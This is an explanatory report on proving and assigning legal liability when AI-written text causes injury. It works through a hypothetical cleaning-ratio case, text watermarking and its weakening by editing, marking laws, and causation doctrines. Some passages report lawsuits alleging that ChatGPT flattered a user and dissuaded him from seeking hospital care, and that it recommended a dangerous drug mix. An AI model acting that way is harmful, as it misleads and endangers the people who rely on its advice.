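Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new words form one block. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so an old word that follows a new one loses its mark too. If the replacements are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the words keep the mark. The expected G is then 107.5 and z is about 1.1. About one unmarked text in seven would score at least that high.

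Trimming a text makes its watermark harder to detect, even if the remaining words are unchanged. If Ben had kept only 40 words with the same proportion of green ones, G would be 26 and z about 1.9.

The strength of a score of 2.1 as evidence depends on how many texts someone is testing. A newspaper that checked 10,000 unmarked articles would wrongly flag about 170 at that level, but Dee's lawyer has one message and a witness who says it came from a chatbot. A count of 115 is nine or ten times as likely in a half-rewritten marked text as in an unmarked one. If the other evidence were evenly balanced, that count would raise the probability that the message came from an AI to about 90%, which is enough for a civil claim. Similarly, a z of 4.2 means that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. It doesn't mean there is a one-in-90,000 chance that a human wrote the message, because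 that probability also depends on the other evidence.

### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Claude uses a version of it. The green-list scheme raises the probability of some words, but SynthID-Text can leave the probabilities unchanged on average, because it draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. Each candidate's score is computed from the key and the preceding words, and the higher score wins each match.

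Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, and the software draws two candidates. Both will be "overcast" 36% of the time and both "grey" 16% of the time. The other 48% of the time there is one of each, and over many sentences the key gives each word the higher score equally often. "Overcast" is therefore chosen 36% plus 24% of the time, which is the original 60%. The chosen words tend to have high scores, so instead of counting green words, the detector averages the scores of the words in a text and checks whether the average is higher than expected by chance.

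The tournament also explains why factual text carries a weaker watermark. If the model is almost certain of the next word, the candidates are usually all the same word, so the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". The ratio in Ana's answer may be just as predictable, so most of the watermark would be in the surrounding sentences.

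Some writers worried that watermarks would make AI text worse. Google served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, thinks quality suffers only in very short texts. The code therefore requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, so a two-sentence answer could lawfully carry none.

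Experiments confirm that editing weakens the signal. In a 2023 follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked text thoroughly. The test then needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark when set to wrongly flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that rewording, translation and mixing with other text also made SynthID-Text much harder to detect. Ana pasted her answer unchanged, so her message is a much better candidate for detection than the handbook.

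Each company has its own key, so Claude's detector would find nothing in a ChatGPT answer. The lawyer would have to try the detectors of both companies Ana might have used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's account of the code, explains that companies must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service that sends a text to the right detector. That would have helped in *Lacey*, where nobody could determine which of three AI tools had produced the false citations.

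A claimant may also have trouble getting access to a detector. Under the code, detection must in principle be free, but in early December 2026 Anthropic offered its text detector only in a private preview. Those eligible included regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some businesses that must check their own output. Claimants' lawyers are not on that list, so a claimant might need Anthropic's cooperation or a court order.

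A positive result could point her to the developer without identifying the deployer, whose instructions to the chatbot may have contributed to the bad answer. Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so it appears whether people use Claude through Anthropic's own app or through another firm's product.

### Matching against the company's logs

A company that keeps its chatbot's answers can search them for Ana's message. It might store the full text or only a hash of each answer. A hash takes up little space and reveals nothing about the contents, but changing a single comma prevents a match. Searching the full text for similar wording still works after trimming and some rewriting. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) reports that searching a database of 15 million AI outputs recognised between 80%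 and 97% of paraphrased passages, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones.

A match with a stored conversation can reveal the date, the account and the exact words, which no watermark contains. But the wording has to be distinctive. "Mix one part concentrate with ten parts water" may appear in thousands of answers, so a match with one of them would not show that Ana's message came from that conversation.

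However, the record may no longer exist, for the same reasons that chat logs are unreliable as court evidence. EU law does not solve this problem. The code treats logging as optional, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that logging needs a registry database. In its guidelines on marking, the European Commission (2026) also takes the view that companies should not process information about who created the content for the purpose of marking or detection. That protects users' privacy, but the law's marking system will not lead an investigator to a person.

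### Detectors that judge style

Companies that sell AI detectors do not have the watermark keys. Instead, they use large collections of human and AI writing to train a program that scores a new text by which kind it resembles more. The user or the company sets the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Anthropic mentions a few patterns typical of AI writing, including frequent use of the word "quietly".

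*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven early detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of the essays as AI-generated, probably because people writing in a second language tend to use plainer, more predictable wording. Some newer detectors are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer.

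The name of the product therefore matters a great deal, and so does the kind of writing. A cleaning instruction is short and formulaic, whoever writes it. Before relying on a score, Dee's lawyer would want to know how often the detector wrongly flags product labels and household advice, since American federal courts consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. She would also have to address the possibility that Ana wrote the instructions herself and asked a chatbot to tidy them up, because a style detector might flag that message too.

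### Who has to mark what

Three sets of rules now require some AI content to carry marks or labels, and they treat text very differently.

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | California: AI Transparency Act | China: labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the marking duties cover text? | Yes | No, only images, video and audio | Yes |
| Duty of the AI company | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | A free detection tool, hidden marks and an optional visible label | Visible labels, and hidden ones in file metadata |
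| Duties of others | Organisations must label some AI text that they publish | Large platforms must show provenance data from January 2027 | Users must declare AI content that they post, and platforms must check for it |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, with later marking for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

The EU's duty to mark falls on the "provider", which in the AI Act includes the company that offers the chatbot. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the part on marking. Under the code, companies normally use two layers of marking, but a watermark alone is enough for free-form text. Companies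 that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Dee would not receive any of that money.

The EU rule on visible labels is narrower. It applies to organisations and professionals that use AI to write text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission does not count messages in a small, closed chat group or an organisation's internal documents as published. On that reading, neither Ana's message nor an internal nursery handbook would need a label, even though the subject was safety.

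The labelling duty also exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. In the Commission's view, the reviewer must at least check the facts, and a spell-check or quick approval is not enough. If an EU government had published the Deloitte report after August 2026, the report would probably have needed a label, since its invented references suggest that nobody had checked it that carefully. Requiring a real check is sensible, but organisations that follow the code don't have to record each review, so an outsider may struggle to prove that no review took place.

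California's act defines generative AI broadly enough to include text generators, but its requirements for marks and detection tools cover only images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment postponed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028. These platforms must not knowingly strip standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. This rule addresses the failures in the *Post*'s test but does not help Ana's neighbours.

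China's rules go furthest for text. A chatbot company must place a visible label in the text or prominently around it, and the label must also appear in files that users copy or export through the product. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then explain the user's own labelling duties and keep relevant logs for at least six months. Investigators could use those logs if the company still had them.

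The hidden marks required in Europe do little for readers. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully while a friend who receives marked content in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. That criticism is right about preventing harm, since a visible "written by AI" might have made Ben ask a question or Cara read the bottle. But a visible label is easy to cut, and Ben had already removed two words that mattered more. A pattern spread through 200 words is more durable evidence of where the text came from.

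### What a mark cannot show

Suppose the lawyer gets access to the detector and Ana's message scores well above the threshold. She then has good evidence that one company's model processed the message, but she does not know whether the model wrote the ratio. If Ana had mistyped the number while tidying up the message, almost every other word would still carry the pattern and the score would barely change. Ben's deletion would have a similarly small effect. Anthropic warns that its watermark cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, even if a human author supplied every fact in it, right or wrong.

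A text can also carry the name of someone who did not write it. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, notes that Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts after the BBC complained that they attributed false reports to the BBC. Apple's software had introduced the errors, but readers saw them under the BBC's name.

A watermark also doesn't show that anyone was careless. Proof that a model produced the text is not evidence of how the developer tested the model, or of whether Ana looked at the label on the bottle. Anthropic states that its watermark does not change who is legally responsible for an output. A person who says "this is from an AI" may owe less to the people who rely on the text, depending on the law of duty and the words they used, but the watermark is the same whether or not they say it.

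A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true. The text would carry the same watermark whether the ratio was right or wrong, and a false picture can have a valid C2PA signature. To learn whether the mistake was in the chatbot's answer, the lawyer needs the answer, either from the company's records or from a copy Ana still has. Without it, the lawyer will have to rely on Ana's memory of a number she read months ago.

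## Testing whether the AI output caused the harm

Suppose the deployer still has Ana's conversation, and it shows the wrong ratio next to the words "outdoors only". Dee's lawyer now knows where the mistake began, but the lawyer still has to show that it caused the harm. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital sent away a watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and he died. His widow's claim failed because treatment would have come too late to save him.

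According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the UKJT thinks the ordinary "but for" test can handle AI harms, and that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss.

### Correcting one mistake at a time

The lawyer imagines one mistake corrected, leaves everything else as it was, and asks whether Dee would still have been injured.

| Mistake | Correction | What must also be true for Dee to be safe |
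|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives the wrong ratio | It gives the right one | Nobody changes the number on the way |
| Ana forwards the answer without its source | She posts nothing, or adds that a chatbot wrote it | Ben does not find the same ratio elsewhere, or he checks it because of the source |
| Ben cuts "outdoors only" | He keeps it | Cara reads the warning and obeys it |
| The nursery issues the page unchecked | Someone compares it with the label | That person notices the difference and corrects the page |
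| Cara uses the mixture in a closed room | She works outdoors | Nothing more |

Each of these mistakes is a cause in fact if the conditions in the last column hold. Some of those conditions are easy to prove. Others require a guess about what a person would have done, such as whether Cara would have obeyed a warning, so the lawyer will want to know whether she followed the handbook's other safety instructions.

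Ana's row has two corrections because it matters what she did wrong. Ben would have had nothing to copy without her message, so forwarding it was a cause of the injury. But passing on a cleaning tip is not obviously careless. If her fault was leaving out the source, the lawyer has to ask what would have happened if the same message had begun with "a chatbot told me this". Ben cut a safety warning, so he might well have cut that too and used the ratio anyway. In that case Ana's carelessness did not cause the injury, even though her message did, and the claim against her fails.

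### What to compare the chatbot's answer with

The lawyer could compare the chatbot's wrong answer with a correct answer, no answer, or whatever Ana would have found on the web. The right comparison depends on the carelessness she alleges.

If Dee argues that the deployer should have made the chatbot refuse questions about mixing chemicals, she must prove what Ana would have done after a refusal. Dee would have been safe if Ana had read the label instead, but if Ana would have copied the same wrong ratio from a gardening forum, Dee would have been injured anyway and the claim against the deployer fails. Defendants will therefore want to show what Ana would have found in a web search.

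Experiments can help test whether the AI output caused the harm. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a trial in which 1,298 UK adults decided what to do about invented medical problems, some with a chatbot and some in a control group without one. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, compared Microsoft's Copilot with Google's ordinary search among 97 adults in Queensland looking for health-care information. Dee's lawyer could commission a similar experiment using the patio question and count the dangerous ratios in each group. The results would show what people like Ana usually find, and Ana's browser history might show what she usually does.

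If the lawyer argues instead that the developer tested its model badly, she has to compare it with a well-tested model, which would also make some mistakes. Suppose the real model gives the dangerous ratio in 5% of its answers to Ana's question, and proper testing would have cut that to 2%. Three in every five dangerous answers were then avoidable, so there is a 60% chance that Ana's was one of them, and the lawyer succeeds on the balance of probabilities. If testing would have cut the rate only to 3%, the chance is 40% and she fails. With an error rate of p for the real model and q for the careful one, the chance is

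(p − q) / p

which is more than a half only if q is less than half of p. English courts have reasoned similarly in some disease cases, asking whether an exposure more than doubled the risk.

Nearly all of the apparent difference between the models in the second case is Ana's bad luck, which she could have had with either. A fresh answer would have been right 97 times in 100 from the careful model and 95 times in 100 from the careless one.

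An expert can measure p by asking the same model Ana's question many times, and the UKJT expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence with experiments of this kind. The careful model's rate is harder to measure because nobody built that model. A later, corrected version or a competitor's model from the same month might stand in for it.

### Proving that Cara relied on the handbook

If Cara mixed the concentrate by eye, as she had for years, the AI-generated text in the handbook did not cause the harm. Suppose the label gives one part concentrate to forty parts water and the handbook gives one to ten. If the mixture left in the bucket is about one to ten, Cara probably followed the handbook. Her own account is weaker evidence, because blaming the handbook helps her.

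The lawyer needs the same proof for the earlier steps in the chain. Ben may have known the dilution ratio from an old job and taken only the wording from Ana. But the text need not be anyone's only reason for acting. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) used interviews and a randomised trial to study how people decide what to do about symptoms. Users tended to let the technology gather the information but made the final decision themselves. Someone who takes a dilution ratio from the text and then makes their own decision has still relied on the ratio.

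### How often people act on chatbot advice

In the largest trial of real-life behaviour, the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% reported following even the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes.

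Those numbers are based on what participants remembered and chose to report. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, so the trial shows how people treat mostly sensible advice. Someone who reports following advice to exercise more might have done so anyway. The control group does not rule this out, because its members were following different advice.

A smaller trial counted recommendations instead of people. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), users of a sleep-advice chatbot followed a median of 47.9% of its recommendations, against 36.7% for a simpler system. A lawyer who quotes a rate of advice-following therefore has to explain whether it is a share of people or of recommendations.

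The best evidence on wrong advice comes from five experiments with 3,132 people, reported by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The questions were about film details so obscure that the AI's advice was usually wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, people without AI got 28% right and those with it got 10% right, but those with AI were more than twice as confident. Small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the AI somewhat less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

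Even an effect that large may not prove much about one person. In the experiment with 310 people, those with AI answered 97 of every 100 questions. Between 41 and 44 of those answers came from people who would otherwise have declined. For any single answer, the chance that the person would have held back without the AI is thus 42% to 45%, which is short of the balance of probabilities. (Some of the others would have answered correctly on their own, so the AI's full effect was larger.)

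The people in the trials also dealt with an AI directly, whereas neither Ben nor Cara knew that an AI was involved. They behaved more like people who trust a neighbour or a workplace manual. Dee's lawyer could use the trials to answer a deployer who insists that nobody acts on chatbot advice, but to show that Cara did, she needs the bucket.

### Advice that delays treatment

Reliance is harder to prove when the harm comes from something a person did not do. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in California in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that when he had severe dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, encouraged him to stay in his recliner and dissuaded him from going to hospital, and that on 13 July he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs. No court has found these allegations to be true. According to MDLinx's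 *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care.

Part of the claim is that Winters kept still because ChatGPT advised it, and his doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement. But by his own account he was often too dizzy to cross a room, so he might have stayed in the chair anyway.

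For the claim about delay, Winters would have to show that with proper advice he would have gone to hospital, that doctors would have found the clots, and that treating them then would have prevented the emergency. Members of his church thought he was crazy for not going, and his wife is a registered nurse. He had also spent years frustrated with doctors and researching his symptoms online before he ever used ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that since he resisted all these people, he would have stayed at home whatever ChatGPT wrote.

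The chat logs may be his best answer. They allegedly show him raising other people's advice and ChatGPT praising him for choosing a path that most people did not understand. Hours before the emergency, he asked about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to hospital, and ChatGPT allegedly reassured him. He was evidently still open to persuasion. In October 2024, ChatGPT had recommended that he see a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. It would be worth finding out whether he did. In product cases, many American states presume that people would have obeyed a proper warning, but California does not.

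The medical evidence is also mixed. On 8 June, paramedics thought he appeared stable. The hospital doctors later said that smaller clots could have caused his earlier symptoms, in which case a scan in June might have found them. In England, that possibility would not be enough to prove causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

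Winters also alleges that ChatGPT's memory of him and its use of religious language deepened his trust. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close they felt to it and how useful they thought it was. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that religious participants in their study were more likely to follow the advice. A jury would learn more from what Winters typed than from this result about a group.

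Another suit filed in California in 2026 raises a simpler question of causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom on the day of his overdose. The family has to prove that he would not have taken that mixture without the advice, but does not have to prove what a doctor would have discovered weeks earlier.

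### When correcting one mistake changes nothing

Suppose another volunteer asked a different chatbot, got the same wrong ratio, and put it on a poster above the nursery's sink. Cara read both the handbook and the poster, and would have followed the wrong one if the other had been right. Applied mechanically, the "but for" test would mean that neither source caused the harm, because correcting either one alone would not have prevented it. American courts have long rejected that result. They count each cause that would have been enough on its own, as in the well-known case of two fires that merged when either would have burned the house down.

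In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) points to the doctrine of material contribution to damage, under which a careless party can be liable for contributing to a harm even though its carelessness did not determine whether the harm happened. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run entirely by people and the other using AI. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold.

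With two equal plants, the example doesn't need the doctrine. If one plant's waste is below the threshold, removing either plant prevents the harm, so each is an ordinary but-for cause. If one plant's waste is above the threshold, each is sufficient alone. Mishcon de Reya describes the doctrine as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient, which takes at least three equal plants. Suppose three volunteers each ask a different chatbot, and the nursery adopts any ratio that two of them agree on. If all three get the same wrong ratio, no single answer was necessary or sufficient.

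Mills & Reeve's description is broader. It covers harm that would have occurred in any event, so it would include the handbook and the poster. Both descriptions require the contributors to be wrongdoers. If the poster's error was nobody's fault, Mandagere's summary suggests that the doctrine would not help Dee.

### When the odds are all anyone can know

In the 2002 case of *Fairchild*, several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. Scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer's carelessness to have materially increased the risk.

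The UKJT suggests that courts might do something similar where an AI is so opaque that it is scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. This would matter most in the 3% example above. There is only a 40% chance that the developer's carelessness caused the dangerous answer, so Dee loses under the ordinary test. She could win under *Fairchild*, because the carelessness raised the risk of a dangerous answer by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%.

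Dee's case does resemble *Fairchild*, because no experiment can recover the answer that a better model would have given Ana. But extending the *Fairchild* rule this far would make developers liable for many errors that careful testing would not have prevented. English courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight, and the hospital's careless use of oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords would not infer that the oxygen was to blame. If Ana might have misread the label herself, Dee's case looks more like *Wilsher*.

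### When nobody knows which chatbot it was

In the version where Ana has deleted the conversation and cannot remember which of two chatbots she used, *Fairchild* does not help. Every employer in that case had exposed the workers to asbestos, whereas one of the two chatbot companies had nothing to do with Ana's answer.

English judges can apply a principle called claimant benevolence when the defendant's own breach made the facts hard to prove. They then read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the UKJT would apply this principle where a company should have recorded certain inputs but did not. The EU's revised product rules go further and let courts presume causation in some cases. Claimant benevolence may not help Ana, because she deleted the conversation herself, and a company that erases old chats on schedule may not have breached any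 duty.

Experiments could still help identify which chatbot gave the dangerous ratio. Suppose people like Ana use chatbot A 70% of the time and chatbot B 30% of the time, and that in tests A gives the dangerous ratio in 5% of answers and B in 20%. Out of 100 questions, A would produce 3.5 dangerous answers on average and B would produce 6. If the dangerous ratio came from one of them, there is a 63% chance that it was B. In theory that meets the balance of probabilities standard, although judges are wary of finding against a company on statistics alone.

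California has another solution, called market-share liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed tumours because their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later nobody could tell which company had made the pills a particular mother took. The state's Supreme Court let the women sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the mother took.

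This reasoning fits chatbots well in one respect, since a few companies handle most of the questions and a claimant could sue nearly all of them. But DES manufacturers used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm, whereas chatbots can differ in how often they give dangerous answers. In the example, B has 30% of the use and 63% of the dangerous answers, so dividing the loss by market share would make A pay for most of B's mistakes. Courts could instead divide the loss by each company's share of the dangerous answers, but they would need reliable experiments on models that the companies may have withdrawn.

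Dee also needs market-share liability less than the women in *Sindell* did. A watermark, a bill or the apps on Ana's phone may identify the chatbot, and Dee can sue the nursery without knowing which one it was. Few American courts have extended the rule beyond DES, and English courts have not adopted it for products.

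## When a later person's act ends an earlier person's liability

Suppose Dee's lawyer has proved that the wrong ratio, Ben's deletion and Cara's use of a closed room were all factual causes of the injury. Each defendant will blame someone later in the chain. The deployer and Ana will blame Ben for cutting "outdoors only", and Ben will blame the nursery for issuing his page unchecked. A court that accepts such an argument releases the earlier person completely. More often, the earlier person stays liable alongside the later one, and the court divides the loss between them.

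### The American and English tests

American judges have traditionally asked whether the later act was reasonably foreseeable. The Third Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, instead uses what lawyers call the "harm within the risk" test. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter in a free online casebook, explains that under section 29, careless people are liable only for harm that comes from the risks that made their conduct careless. Section 34 applies this test when somebody else's act, or a natural event, comes between the carelessness and the harm.

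A wrong dilution ratio is dangerous because over-strong chemicals injure people. Suppose Cara had fallen on the stairs and broken her wrist on her way to consult the handbook page. The chatbot's answer would be a but-for cause of her injury, since the page would not have existed without it. But nobody would be liable to her for supplying the wrong ratio, because a fall is not the kind of harm that makes a wrong ratio dangerous.

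In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), wind blew a trampoline from a yard onto a gravel road, where a motorist lost control and crashed. The trial court dismissed the claim against the trampoline's owners. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's test, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent, and sent the case back. The wind was a weak defense for the owners, because the risk that wind will move a trampoline is a good reason to tie it down.

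In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court considered a later act that was a crime. A drunken passenger attacked a Denver cab driver, and Jose Garcia, who was waiting for a cab nearby, tried to help. The passenger then stole the cab and ran Garcia over. A jury found that the cab company should have installed protective devices such as a partition, and held it liable along with the attacker. A lower court overturned part of the verdict, but the Supreme Court restored it.

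In Colorado, even a crime does not release the earlier person if it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a thoughtful person would allow for it. An unconnected event, such as lightning striking a rescuer at a house fire, generally does. The justices also thought that the foreseeability and risk tests were compatible, so the choice between them should matter little in Dee's case. Juries normally decide the question, and a judge decides it only if reasonable people could reach just one answer. A deployer would therefore struggle to end Dee's claim early on this ground.

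English law has no single test for a new intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. In *Chubb Fire v Vicar of Spalding* (2010), vandals had let off a powder fire extinguisher inside a church. The Court of Appeal considered whether the vandals' act had made the supplier's mistake merely part of the background, and whether the act was deliberate or wholly unreasonable, foreseeable, and independent of the supplier. The court held that the supplier was not liable for the mess.

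### Passing the text on unchanged

Ana changed nothing in the chatbot's answer. Forwarding of this kind is very unlikely to release the deployer, because people paste chatbot answers into messages and documents every day, and many products have a button for copying them. Pearson (2026) gives an example in which sharing and search algorithms carry one user's post of invented AI content much further than the user anticipated. The user's surprise is understandable, but a company with millions of users should expect some of its answers to spread. (Repeating a false statement about a person has rules of its own.)

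The earlier person can also remain liable after months have passed and several other people have been involved. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, discuss *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York case from the 1920s about a shopkeeper who had unlawfully sold an air rifle to a boy. Months later the rifle injured a child, after the boy, his mother, a friend and somebody else had all played a part. The court held the shopkeeper liable because the danger he had created had not "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". Similarly, a wrong ratio in a handbook can be just as dangerous after the book has sat on a shelf for months.

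Knobe and Shapiro doubt that the image of a force coming to rest explains the decision. In their own theory, the outcome depends on how abnormal each person's conduct was. Under that theory too, forwarding a cleaning tip does little to release anyone from liability.

It is harder to say whether Ana stays liable after Ben copies her message. She wrote to neighbours with patios, so she could expect one of them to try the ratio or mention it to a friend. She had much less reason to expect it to end up in a workplace manual. If she owed a duty only to her neighbours, she does not need to argue that Ben's copying ended her liability.

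### Cutting out a warning

Warnings tend to disappear as people copy text. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes usually appears beside the conversation, so Ana's pasted copy lacks it even though she has not changed a word. A warning inside the answer lasts longer, but if each person who passes the text on keeps it nine times out of ten, only 59% of copies will still have it after five people (0.9^5). Any one deletion may be a surprise, but a deployer should expect many across all its answers. It can reduce the problem by making the condition part of the instruction, as in "for an outdoor patio, mix one part to forty", which is harder to trim than two words at the end.

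Ben is the person most clearly at fault for the missing warning. Deleting "outdoors only" was careless because someone might then use the chemical indoors, and Cara did. He may argue that the right ratio would have hurt nobody even in a closed room, so the real danger was the chatbot's wrong ratio. But the chatbot's mistake came before his, and the law does not treat an existing defect as a later act that ends his liability.

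Ana's best argument is that she passed on the warning that would have kept Dee safe, and a stranger deleted it for his own purposes.

The deployer's position is weaker because the number was also wrong. If the chatbot had given the correct patio ratio, and that mixture had been harmful indoors, the deployer would not have been careless and would not need the law of intervening acts. But in the example it supplied a dangerous number with a partial safeguard, and the safeguard was lost. An American judge would probably let a jury decide whether that loss was foreseeable, provided the lawyer had already proved duty and breach.

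English judges are less willing to release someone from liability when a later person was careless than when the later person acted deliberately, but they sometimes do so for carelessness too. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car near the end of a tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the tunnel, then sent an officer back through it against the traffic, and the officer collided with a car. The Court of Appeal held the inspector liable and released the first driver. Ben's mistake was much more ordinary, since editors shorten text and can easily cut two words that look like a detail.

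### Adoption by someone who should have checked

The nursery had its own duty to the children, and it issued the page without comparing it with the label. It will be liable for that, but its omission does not automatically release anyone else. Under section 452 of the Second Restatement, the version before the current one, someone who carelessly creates a risk of harm is not released by another person's failure to prevent that harm, unless the whole duty to prevent it has shifted to that other person.

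In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a woman injured her knee at work, and a doctor later carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held that this advice did not end the employer's responsibility for the loss of the leg, even though the doctor was an expert with a separate duty to the patient.

The earlier person has a better argument for escaping liability if they had good reason to rely on the later check. A company that sells legal research software to law firms can expect lawyers to verify the results, because courts require it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) also reports that, under the UKJT statement, a professional who fails to check AI output for invented material may be negligent. The software company might therefore avoid paying for an error that a lawyer should have caught.

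The deployer of a general chatbot had no reason to rely on the nursery to read the label, because it was answering a question about a patio from a private person, who would not usually have a safety officer. If the nursery's manager had asked and mentioned the nursery, the deployer could have said that it expected a workplace to read the label. But it would also have known that children might be nearby, which would make its mistake worse.

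Ben and the nursery would probably both stay liable to Dee. The nursery ought to check the text it is given, and Ben might reasonably have expected somebody there to read his. But he made the check less likely to work, because a manager who saw "outdoors only" on a page for indoor volunteers would have had a reason to pick up the bottle.

### Deliberate misuse

The answer changes if Ben cut the warning because he wanted to hurt someone. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's analogy with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that criminals sometimes use its knives, but it is not generally liable for stabbings because the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. By the same reasoning, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI.

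Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives two exceptions to this rule, which Legal IT Insider leaves out. The company may be liable if its AI was "obviously dangerous", or if it could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. The taskforce adds that the more general-purpose the system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be. The kitchen knife analogy would be very unlikely to help a company that sold a tool built to produce convincing but unsafe chemical instructions, but it fits a chatbot that answers questions on every subject much better.

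The second exception is likely to cause more argument, because a chatbot company, unlike a knife manufacturer, can watch how people use its product. After the British Columbia school shooting, for example, a court might have to decide whether OpenAI, which had already flagged the suspect's chats and banned the account, should have called the police earlier. That is a question about duty, and a company could defend itself much more easily if nobody had flagged the misuse.

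The American rule is somewhat less favourable to companies. As the Colorado case shows, a later crime does not automatically end an earlier person's liability if the crime was foreseeable. English law will often reach the same result through its exception for preventable misuse, since people rarely have a duty to prevent something they had no reason to expect.

### A victim who ignores an obvious danger

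Dee is a small child and can hardly be blamed. Suppose instead that the mixture injures Cara, who had seen the warning on the bottle and carried on after her eyes began to sting. Her conduct would usually reduce her damages but not end her claim. The UKJT's examples of such conduct are a user who ignores an AI system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT's view that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability".

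Only extreme conduct by the injured person ends the earlier person's liability. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide to the common law, describes a woman who needed a neck brace because of the defendant's carelessness. The brace restricted her vision and she fell, and she recovered damages for the fall too. By contrast, someone who knows that an earlier injury has weakened their leg and then jumps down a flight of stairs usually recovers nothing for the new injury. Cara's persistence with stinging eyes was unwise, but it was closer to carelessness than to jumping down the stairs.

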